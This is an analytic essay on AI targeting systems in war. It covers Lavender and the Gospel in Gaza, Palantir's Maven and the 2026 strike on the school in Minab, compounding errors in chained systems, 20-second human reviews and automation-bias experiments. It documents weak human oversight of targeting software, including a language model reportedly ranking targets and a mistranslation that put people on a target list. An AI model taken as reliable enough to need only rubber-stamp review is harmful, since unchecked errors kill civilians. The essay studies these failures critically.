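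An officer could truthfully call this model 90 per cent accurate, because it catches 90 per cent of members. The officer could also say 99 per cent, the share of non-members it leaves alone, or 98.9 per cent, the share of all people it classifies correctly. The figure that matters to someone on the list is the share of people on it who are members, which none of these measures. For that share to reach nine in ten, the agency would have to cut the number of people wrongly flagged from 9,900 to 1,000, or about 0.1 per cent of non-members.

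As with the rocket launchers, the result depends on how rare members are. If 100,000 of the million people were members, 91 per cent of the people the same model flagged would be members. A claim that a model is "90 per cent accurate" is therefore uninformative unless we know what the 90 per cent is a share of.

### Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine on 3 April 2024, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of the same name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the findings, the system gave people a score from 1 to 100 and flagged as many as 37,000 as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad in the first weeks of the war.

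The figure of 37,000 depends on a threshold and is not an estimate of how many members there were. Officers reportedly set the threshold, according to Human Rights Watch. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, also describes it as adjustable. Lowering it would have lengthened the list, and one of the officers, quoted by Ynetnews, said that commanders "were always pressuring us" for more targets.

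The sources said the intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions, found them 90 per cent accurate and got approval to use the system widely. If the unit sampled people whom Lavender had flagged, one in ten of those flagged was misidentified, or about 3,700 of the 37,000. This would be much better than the invented model above, because a percentage of the people flagged already accounts for how rare members are. If the 90 per cent was instead the share of known members that Lavender caught, most of the list could be wrong. The reports support the first reading, since they describe errors in roughly one in ten identifications.

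Even on that reading, the figure applies only to the threshold at the time of the check. Suppose the list had 20,000 names when the unit found it 90 per cent correct. The army then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people with weaker scores, only 60 per cent of whom are members. The list now has 37,000 names, and 8,800 of them, nearly one in four, are wrong. Officers may still be quoting the 90 per cent figure.

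The error rate also depends on how the unit defines a member. Fortune reports that the training data included civil defence workers, who do rescue work. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a flagged rescue worker as a success. They also had only the army's own intelligence to check the predictions against. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that nobody independent has audited the error rate.

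The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. It also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

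The first part of this denial is compatible with what the officers said, since they described a list of candidates whom a human had to approve, even if the approval reportedly took about 20 seconds. The directives may well require an independent examination too. But the +972 text that Longreads (2024) reproduces says that, early in the war, officers did not have to check thoroughly why Lavender had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. A copy of the directives wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about what happened in practice.

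The military's denial that it uses prediction is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch found a presentation from February 2023 in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the unit had first used it in Gaza in 2021 and that it rated people by how likely they were to be associated with a militant group. The tool might not have been Lavender, and the army might have stopped using it before October 2023. The military could clear this up, but Human Rights Watch sent it detailed questions and had received no answer when it published *Gaza* about four months later. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to them.

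Human Rights Watch thinks that the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), Israel's system for recommending buildings to target, probably learns in the same way as Lavender, though less is public about it. Its targets reportedly include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in May 2021 "the machine" produced 100 in one day. These figures count recommended targets rather than strikes. The Conversation reports that a former intelligence officer called the process a "mass assassination factory". In June 2024 the military said that the Gospel only directs analysts to objects that may be connected to armed groups, and that the analysts must investigate them independently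 and get an officer's approval. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that such systems made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

### Why the errors are hard to discover

When a spam filter hides a genuine message, the recipient can mark it as a mistake, and the developers can use that correction to improve the filter. A man whom a targeting program wrongly flags usually doesn't know that it has scored him, so he can't report the mistake. If a strike kills him, his family may not know that there was a score to dispute.

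The attacker's own records may not reveal the mistake either. Privacy International notes that the US government classed most of the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by drones in Pakistan as extremists. Just Security cites records in which US officials listed the great majority of the dead as "unknown". The two accounts disagree about the label, but a wrongly flagged man would be hard to find under either one. If officials relied on the "extremist" label to judge accuracy, nearly every strike would appear to have killed the intended people.

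To discover the error, someone would have to establish who the man was from evidence not used in the score, such as interviews with his neighbours and employer or captured membership lists. They would then have to tell the people who maintain the model. Armed forces seldom do this for one suspected junior fighter in a place they are still bombing. Checking the phone records again wouldn't reveal the error, because the same records produced the score.

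Errors can also spread. According to one of the Skynet slides, analysts should examine a suspect's contacts and meeting places, then repeat the procedure with the phones they find. If the first suspect was innocent, the next round starts from an innocent person's contacts. Errors would spread in a similar way if developers added the people a classifier had flagged to its list of known members. The classifier would learn to flag more people like them, and its later predictions would agree with its earlier ones. No public evidence shows whether Lavender's developers did this.

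Analysts sometimes reject a recommendation, and those rejections are the closest thing to corrections that a model could learn from. After the fighting of May 2021, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank generally sympathetic to the Israeli military, reported that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the army had discarded intelligence that analysts judged not to show a target.

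## How chained systems lose track of where a target came from

Other software usually merges a detector's boxes and a person's suspicion score with older records and many other feeds before a commander sees the result. Each time information passes from one program to another, its source, its date and any doubts about it can be lost. A commander may then approve an attack on the wrong building even though every program worked as its developers intended. The best-documented case is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

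### What the Maven Smart System combines

*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System fuses more than 150 data inputs. Katrina Manson, interviewed for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, compared the display to "Google Earth for war". White dots cover a map, each with coordinates, an elevation, and a description of what is there and whether it is friendly. The US military has more than 25,000 accounts on the system.

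Some of the inputs come from object detectors. Palantir builds the display, but Manson said that companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services make the AI. Their choices limit what people later in the chain can learn. In one early case, Microsoft found it too hard to distinguish finer classes of object and settled for two, "people and vehicles". An analyst who saw a box marked "person" might not have known that the detector had no class for children. Manson stressed that the algorithms have since improved.

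Other inputs are databases that people maintain by hand. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes a Defense Intelligence Agency database of thousands of possible enemy locations. Each entry has a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping it up to date.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model, Claude, does inside Maven. Albergotti (2026) reports that it scans and summarises relevant documents. The Washington Post reported that Maven, which Claude partly powers, suggested targets in Iran and ranked them by importance, but did not specify how much of this Claude did. The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets and only helps to identify "points of interest".

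The last two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a "point of interest" can be a target that nobody has approved yet. Manson said that when the Americans passed Russian positions to Ukraine, they used the term for everything short of a target so that they wouldn't count as direct participants in the war.

### What drops out along the way

The table follows an invented building through four transfers.

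| Transfer | What comes in | What goes out | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst's note becomes a database entry | "Possibly military storage, judging by two trucks. Check again." | Category: military storage | The doubt, and the reason for it |
| Mapping software imports the entry | An entry from 2019 | A dot, last updated today | The age of the information |
| A detector processes a new image | A truck in the yard | "Truck, 0.9" beside the dot | The fact that 0.9 applies to the truck and not to the building |
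| A language model summarises the file | The dot, the category and the truck | "Active military storage site" | Anything that might make a reader hesitate |

A lawyer who reads only the last line can't tell that the evidence against the building is two trucks an analyst saw in 2019 and one truck seen this week. No step contains an obvious mistake. The database had no field for recording doubt, the import did happen today, the truck was there, and the summary fairly describes the file as it stood.

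Repeated information can also look like confirmation. If an intelligence report copies the database entry and a language model then summarises both, a reader sees two sources that agree. Asking a language model to draft a justification for a strike would add another risk, because the task is to support a conclusion. If the record lists the site as military, the model will write fluently on that assumption, as human staff officers also do, but faster.

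Software can preserve this information if developers attach the original record and its date to every statement, so that a reviewer can open the 2019 note with one click. There is no public information on how consistently Maven did this before the war.

### How errors build up

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes an AI kill chain as a series of algorithms "chained together", each with its own flaws and each feeding the next. The simplest way to see the effect is to suppose that every stage is right 95 per cent of the time and that the stages fail independently. The chance that four stages are all right is then

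0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

or 81 per cent. With six stages it is 74 per cent. Out of 1,000 targets, about 185 would contain at least one error after four stages and about 265 after six. Some of those errors would be harmless, such as a wrong date on a picture of a real missile base.

In practice, the stages' errors are correlated, because the stages share inputs and have trouble with the same cases. If all the stages failed on the same 5 per cent of targets, they would all be right on the other 95 per cent, a higher share than if their errors were independent, but no stage could catch another's mistakes.

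This matters most for the reviews meant to remove bad targets. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and four reviewers check the list in turn. A reviewer with good evidence catches 80 per cent of the wrong targets that reach them.

| What the reviewers rely on | Wrong targets left, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Each has separate evidence | Fewer than 1 (0.08 on average) |
| All four have the same evidence, so the last three catch nothing the first one missed | 10 |
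| All four rely on the record that contains the error | 50 |

When a military describes its four layers of review, it usually has the first row in mind, but all three rows look the same to outsiders.

The final output doesn't show which stage failed. A target marked in the wrong place could result from a detector error, an outdated entry, a faulty merge or an inaccurate summary. An investigator can find the fault only by comparing what each stage received with what it passed on. Testing the stages one at a time may not reveal it, since each could have handled a false input correctly.

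### How the school in Minab became a target

Most of what follows comes from officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They said they could share only some of the details. As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), so outsiders cannot compare the officials' accounts with the report.

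The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. Satellite images show that by 2017 at the latest, it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. The New York Times found that the watchtowers were gone, the school had three public entrances, and its walls were now blue and pink. A 2018 image shows a football pitch, play markings and lines where pupils assembled. Albergotti, citing Reuters, notes that the school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

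The main American database for targeting continued to list the site as a Guard Corps facility. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for updating the entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency had given more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy, according to The New York Times. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

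In the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack. Diplomatic talks had just collapsed, according to The New Indian Express. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, citing Bloomberg's investigation, reports that staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 targets in a few days, work that would once have taken weeks or months. Officials said Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

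Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, went further in a clip that Democracy Now! broadcast. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, while in this campaign one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, the work per target would have fallen from 50–100 hours to less than two and a half minutes. Sankar has a product to sell, and his figure presumably leaves out the lawyers and commanders who review the result. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone could check a building's history in that time.

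Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with the other candidates. Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials said some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why those people expected this.

Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* relays a CNN report that senior officers had received messages that intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a June report in The New York Times that the targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is puzzling because imagery of that age would date from 2019, and commercial images already showed the football pitch in 2018.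 The staff may have had a poorer image, or a good one in which nobody recognised what the markings meant.

Around three dozen people took part in the process before the first missile launched. Lawyers considered whether the target was lawful, and specialists estimated the harm to civilians. The commander judged that there was enough intelligence and that the precautions were adequate. Staff documented every step. The investigators found that people all along the chain were highly confident that the site still belonged to the Guard Corps. This is the situation in the third row of the table of reviewers above, with dozens of people instead of four.

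Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory. A programme the department set up in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and analysing the risks to them. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Bloomberg's sources said that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had cut several of the teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in total. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The sources also blamed the lack of a review on a decision to keep the team out of planning.

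Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. It is less certain that it would have saved the school, and Bloomberg leaves that question open. But the programme would at least have made someone responsible for checking who was in and around the building, and that person could have noticed a playground even if they still believed the database.

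Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds. The counts of the dead differ:

- In early March, Iranian officials gave a figure of at least 175. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists with dozens of names and matched some of them to details on body bags and coffins.
- Later that month Livingstone reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under the age of 12, and attributed this to UN and Iranian officials.
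- In early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156, with a breakdown that appears in DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. It consists of 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, the unborn child of one of the teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic.
- Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers, also counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).
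- Bloomberg's figure is more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.
- UN investigators, who found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, gave more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children.

The later counts agree closely. The prosecutor's is the most detailed, although it comes from a government at war with the United States.

### Whether the software was to blame

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which probably reflected a common human error. The former officials who spoke to Albergotti blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists.

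An outdated record and a chain of reviewers who trust earlier checks are enough to cause a strike on the wrong building, even without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had relied on outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified it. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin", a description that could also apply to the Minab entry.

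Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because a closer look at the satellite imagery or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. He may be right about what the technology can do, but under the usual practice he describes, reviewers request computer analysis of a target's images if they notice an anomaly. The check was therefore available mainly to someone who already suspected a problem, and nobody is known to have requested it.

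His article also said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites already on its lists. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's later account, in which the Minab site passed through Maven and came out as a recommendation. That account doesn't establish that Claude was involved, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes reporting that this attack did not necessarily use Maven's Claude-powered tools.

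Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

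Palantir's statement can be true even if the software contributed. If the company expects the military to check the age of the data, and the military's staff expect the software to do it, nobody checks. Before Maven, an officer who compiled a list by hand would have had less reason to think someone else had checked.

The officials who described the inquiry said that Central Command's staff relied too much on AI. This is the most direct evidence that the software's role was not trivial, and it comes from people who saw far more than the officials quoted in March, when the inquiry had barely begun. But "relied too much" could mean that reviewers skipped a check they would otherwise have made, or only that they accepted Maven's ranking of a site they would have approved anyway. The unpublished report may contain the answer.

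The other criticism of Maven, made by Defense One (2026), is that it lets the targeting process move faster than people can validate its steps. Intelligence officers are supposed to update old Defense Intelligence Agency data with recent satellite imagery, and a shortage of time could well explain why this failed. But it can't explain the database entry, which had been wrong for about nine years before the rush began. The software also didn't impose the deadline. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit planned targets is different from a rush under attack, especially in an operation launched by choice.

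The neglected record therefore looks like the main cause. Maven probably made staff less likely to catch the error, because it shortened the time for review and gave them a reason to think the data had already been checked. In O'Connor's article, Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error.

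We can't tell from this case how common such errors are. Minab became known because the missiles killed so many children in a place anyone could look up on a satellite map. If another old entry led to a strike on an empty warehouse that had changed owners, few people outside Iran would hear of it.

### Opacity without a faulty model

In the Minab case, the reviewers lacked ordinary information about when someone had last verified the entry and what the analyst had written in 2019. Nothing in the public account depends on a neural network that people couldn't understand. Explaining how Maven ranked the site wouldn't have supplied that information, because the explanation would probably have been that the site belonged to the Guard Corps navy, a high priority for the first day.

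Even people close to the strike had trouble working out how the building became a target. In March, one person told The Washington Post that it had been on the target list as a factory. A second mentioned an arms depot in the same area and didn't know whether officials had confused the two. A third said there was "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

This kind of opacity is easier to remove than the opacity inside a neural network. The military could connect the two databases, show the date of the last check beside every target, and block approval when that check is too old. It has since done some of this. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a second Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies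 and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the school from the list, the old entry remains until the responsible agency changes it, and the next program to import that entry will again show the school as a Guard Corps facility. The new check also adds a stage to the chain. Staff trusted Maven to catch stale data before it had any function for doing so. They now have better grounds for that trust, which gives them less reason to look for the errors Maven misses.

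## What human reviewers can check before a strike

Armed forces usually answer concerns about targeting software by pointing to the person who approves each strike. How much protection this gives depends on whether that person checks the software's recommendation before approving it. An officer can click "accept" after only reading the recommendation, but checking it requires looking at information that could show it to be wrong and being free to reject it.

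### What a check needs

Software may wrongly flag a man as a member of an armed group because his phone has often called fighters, when a fighter who previously owned the phone made those calls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) relays +972 Magazine's report that Lavender, the Israeli system that rates people in Gaza, mistakenly picked out some people who had inherited a phone number or shared a name with a Hamas member.

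An officer could catch the mistake, given five things:

- Underlying evidence: A list of calls with dates might show that the pattern changed suddenly last month. A score of 87 wouldn't.
- Time: The officer has to read the list and probably ask someone for more information.
- Competence: The officer needs to understand the language of the calls and know that families there pass phones on.
- An independent source: This could be a recording of the man's voice or a report from someone who knows him.
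- Authority to refuse: The officer has to be able to leave the man off the list without a commander putting him back on to keep up the numbers.

More time to review a strike doesn't make up for missing information. An officer who can see only the system's score can't check the evidence behind it, even with an extra hour.

Some recommendations are much easier to check than others, so a short review can be adequate. If a detector has drawn a box round a tank in an empty field, a trained analyst may need only a few seconds to check it.

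Human reviewers can catch even serious software errors. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf describes a case that the Associated Press uncovered in Israel. A language model translating intercepted Arabic mistranslated the word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Somebody caught the error, presumably by going back to the Arabic. Khlaaf doubts that staff under time pressure will always do so.

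### What officers have said about their own reviews

One of the Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine about Lavender said that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male, according to the text Longreads reproduces. He said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp".

Checking that a target is male would catch the error if a woman were using a suspect's phone, but not if another man had inherited it. The army used to be more careful. Fortune notes that it allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment had found the target to be a senior Hamas operative.

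The Guardian published a similar account, but The Conversation points out that it drew on the same six sources, so it isn't independent confirmation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) says the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. It cites a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and says that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* repeats the 20-second figure and adds that the officers knew Lavender misidentified people.

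The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the officer described how long he took, not how long he was allowed. Commanders could have accepted a certain error rate and let officers review as quickly as they liked. But we can't infer the average across thousands of targets from one officer's habit, and nobody has published the review times needed to calculate it.

The American testimony is more limited. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises an interview in which Katrina Manson described an army artillery targeter. He was sceptical of the software at first, but came round to it and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. We don't know how many of those targets were wrong. If they were mostly tanks in open country, he may have been right to click quickly. But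 it is worrying that his scepticism faded even though he still couldn't see why the software had flagged them.

### "Humans will always make final decisions"

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said on 11 March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). The Israeli position, as The Philadelphia Inquirer paraphrases it, is that the software only advises and humans make the key decisions.

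Both statements could be true of an officer who clicks "accept" every 20 seconds, because he makes the final decision. Neither describes what he checks before approving a strike. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson calls the assurance insufficient for this reason. She wants to know how little time people now spend on each decision, and whether they doubt the machine or themselves first.

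The promise also goes further than American policy. Manson told Hendrix that the Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which she thinks implies something closer to supervision. When she studied Maven in 2023 and 2024, its developers counted six points in their decision process that involved a human. Computers were taking over at three of them, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision, but software supplied more of the information the commander saw.

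Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of targeting decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Khlaaf overgeneralizes when she calls the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice on the grounds that people under pressure simply approve what the software recommends. A person who usually clicks "accept" can still stop a strike, and somebody did catch the mistake in the "payload" case, which she cites.

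Armed forces could settle much of this by publishing how long they take over each decision and how many sources they use to confirm each target, two of the things Manson says they would have to disclose. The share of recommendations that reviewers reject would also help, but if they reject only 1 per cent, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking. Airports deal with the same problem by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of bags and counting how many the screeners catch. A military could similarly add known errors to a reviewer's queue, as long as it removed them before anyone fired.

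### How much time each target could get

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. With a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders also hoped that units could one day make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people reviewed 1,000 recommendations an hour, the time for each would be

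20 people × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 recommendations = 72 seconds

This calculation illustrates the time constraint but doesn't measure what reviewers actually do. Probasco reports the 1,000 decisions as a goal for firing units, not for the cell of 20. The calculation also assumes that everyone reviews without a break and that only one person checks each recommendation. If two people had to review each one separately, each would have 36 seconds to do so.

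Software that finds more targets leaves reviewers even less time for each one unless the army adds staff. According to GZERO Media, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. With 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, this increase would cut the time per target from about 29 minutes to just under 6. In practice, staff may discard many of the 5,000 without a full review.

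An average of 72 seconds per target also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. They could spend 10 seconds on each of 900 easy targets and still have more than 10 minutes for each of the other 100. This is the strongest argument for reviewing targets so quickly, and experienced staff probably do something like it. But they have to know which targets are hard to assess. If the anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg are right, reviewers were highly confident that the school in Minab was still a military site, so they might have treated it as an easy case.

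Commanders also have some control over how long reviewers spend on each name, and allowing only 20 seconds is a choice to get targets sooner. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 people Lavender reportedly flagged in about 26 eight-hour days. At an hour each, 100 officers would need about 46 such days. That is slow for an army at war, and some targets would move in the meantime, but it is possible.

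### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can get people killed. So can its opposite, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. The participants were 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

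In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers an estimated 20 per cent of the time. The estimate was 25 per cent for people with a little more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

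These figures measure how much people relied on advice, and some of that reliance was sensible. About half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer often improved it. Participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. They followed a well-tested human analyst slightly more often than a well-tested AI, so the effect was not specific to machines.

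In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with advice from an AI | 516 | 1,592 |
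| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages in the second row look low because they include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake. The more useful third row shows that even with the correct answer in front of them, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12, less than half as often as the public.

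The last row is doubtful evidence of algorithm aversion, though Kahn and colleagues interpret it that way and conclude that cadets were as reluctant as the public to follow good advice. The 702 members of the public did five easier rounds each, and about 45 per cent of rounds had AI advice, which makes about 1,580 rounds, close to the count of 1,592. So the count seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

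The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain it, though they don't claim to have proved this. Cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the public, but the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. They couldn't adjust for every other way in which people who choose West Point differ from the public, or for the three years between the surveys, when chatbots became common.

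### What the laboratory leaves out

The task in these experiments is easier to check than much real targeting. In the easier rounds, participants could find the right answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide, but an officer reviewing a suspicion score has no such guide.

Participants also have little chance to build trust in ten rounds when half of the advice is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation bias errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This is plausible because someone who has just accepted 200 correct recommendations has little reason to examine the next one. The experiments may therefore understate automation bias with accurate software, and improving the software could make reviewers less likely to catch its remaining errors.

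Other differences point the opposite way. Trained analysts have years of practice, and they can ask a colleague or wait for another picture. They also know that a mistake could kill someone, whereas the cadets were doing a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. These studies don't show which differences matter more. The experiments also didn't test errors of omission, such as failing to notice a civilian because the software raised no alert.

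The participants also had no orders to trust the AI. Kahn and colleagues note that if a military's procedures tell staff to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not the user's psychology. The officers' account of Lavender fits this description, because they said the army had given sweeping approval to adopt its lists. Training officers to be more sceptical wouldn't help much if their orders stayed the same.

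Accidents show that trained crews can trust automated systems too much or too little, so a rule of always distrusting them would not prevent every mistake. In 2003, failures in the US Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people in friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

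### Human judgement and the Kabul strike

Defenders of targeting software can fairly reply that human targeting is also opaque and that people made terrible mistakes before AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the bombings of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 supports this reply. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and American forces expected another attack. They followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours, convinced that the driver was working for Islamic State and had loaded explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had been loading containers of water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children.

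There is no public report that software picked out Ahmadi. The people who picked him out had live video and hours to study it, far more than 72 seconds. But they had no independent source who knew him, and they interpreted each new stop based on what they already believed. In the first days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake less than three weeks after the strike, following an investigation by The New York Times.

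Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, then interviewed 29 people, including 22 who had been directly involved. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Intelligence reports had mentioned a white Corolla, and once the team found one, it interpreted ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. He also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss. He recommended assigning someone on the strike team to question its conclusions.

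Said would not have learned most of this by querying a model, which can only process the inputs that someone gives it. He could ask people what they had expected to see, which warnings had reached them and what they would have done with one more piece of information, then compare their answers with one another and with the video. A witness can also volunteer something the investigator didn't think to ask about, and can face punishment for lying or for negligence.

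A model's score is easier to test than a drone crew's judgment in one respect, because an engineer with the stored inputs and the right version can run the model again with a single detail changed, such as the colour of the car, and see whether the score changes. A crew cannot repeat its decision this way, since its members now know the outcome. People also forget, and they give accounts that protect themselves. After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, the ship's recorded data showed that the plane had been climbing, though crew members had reported it descending.

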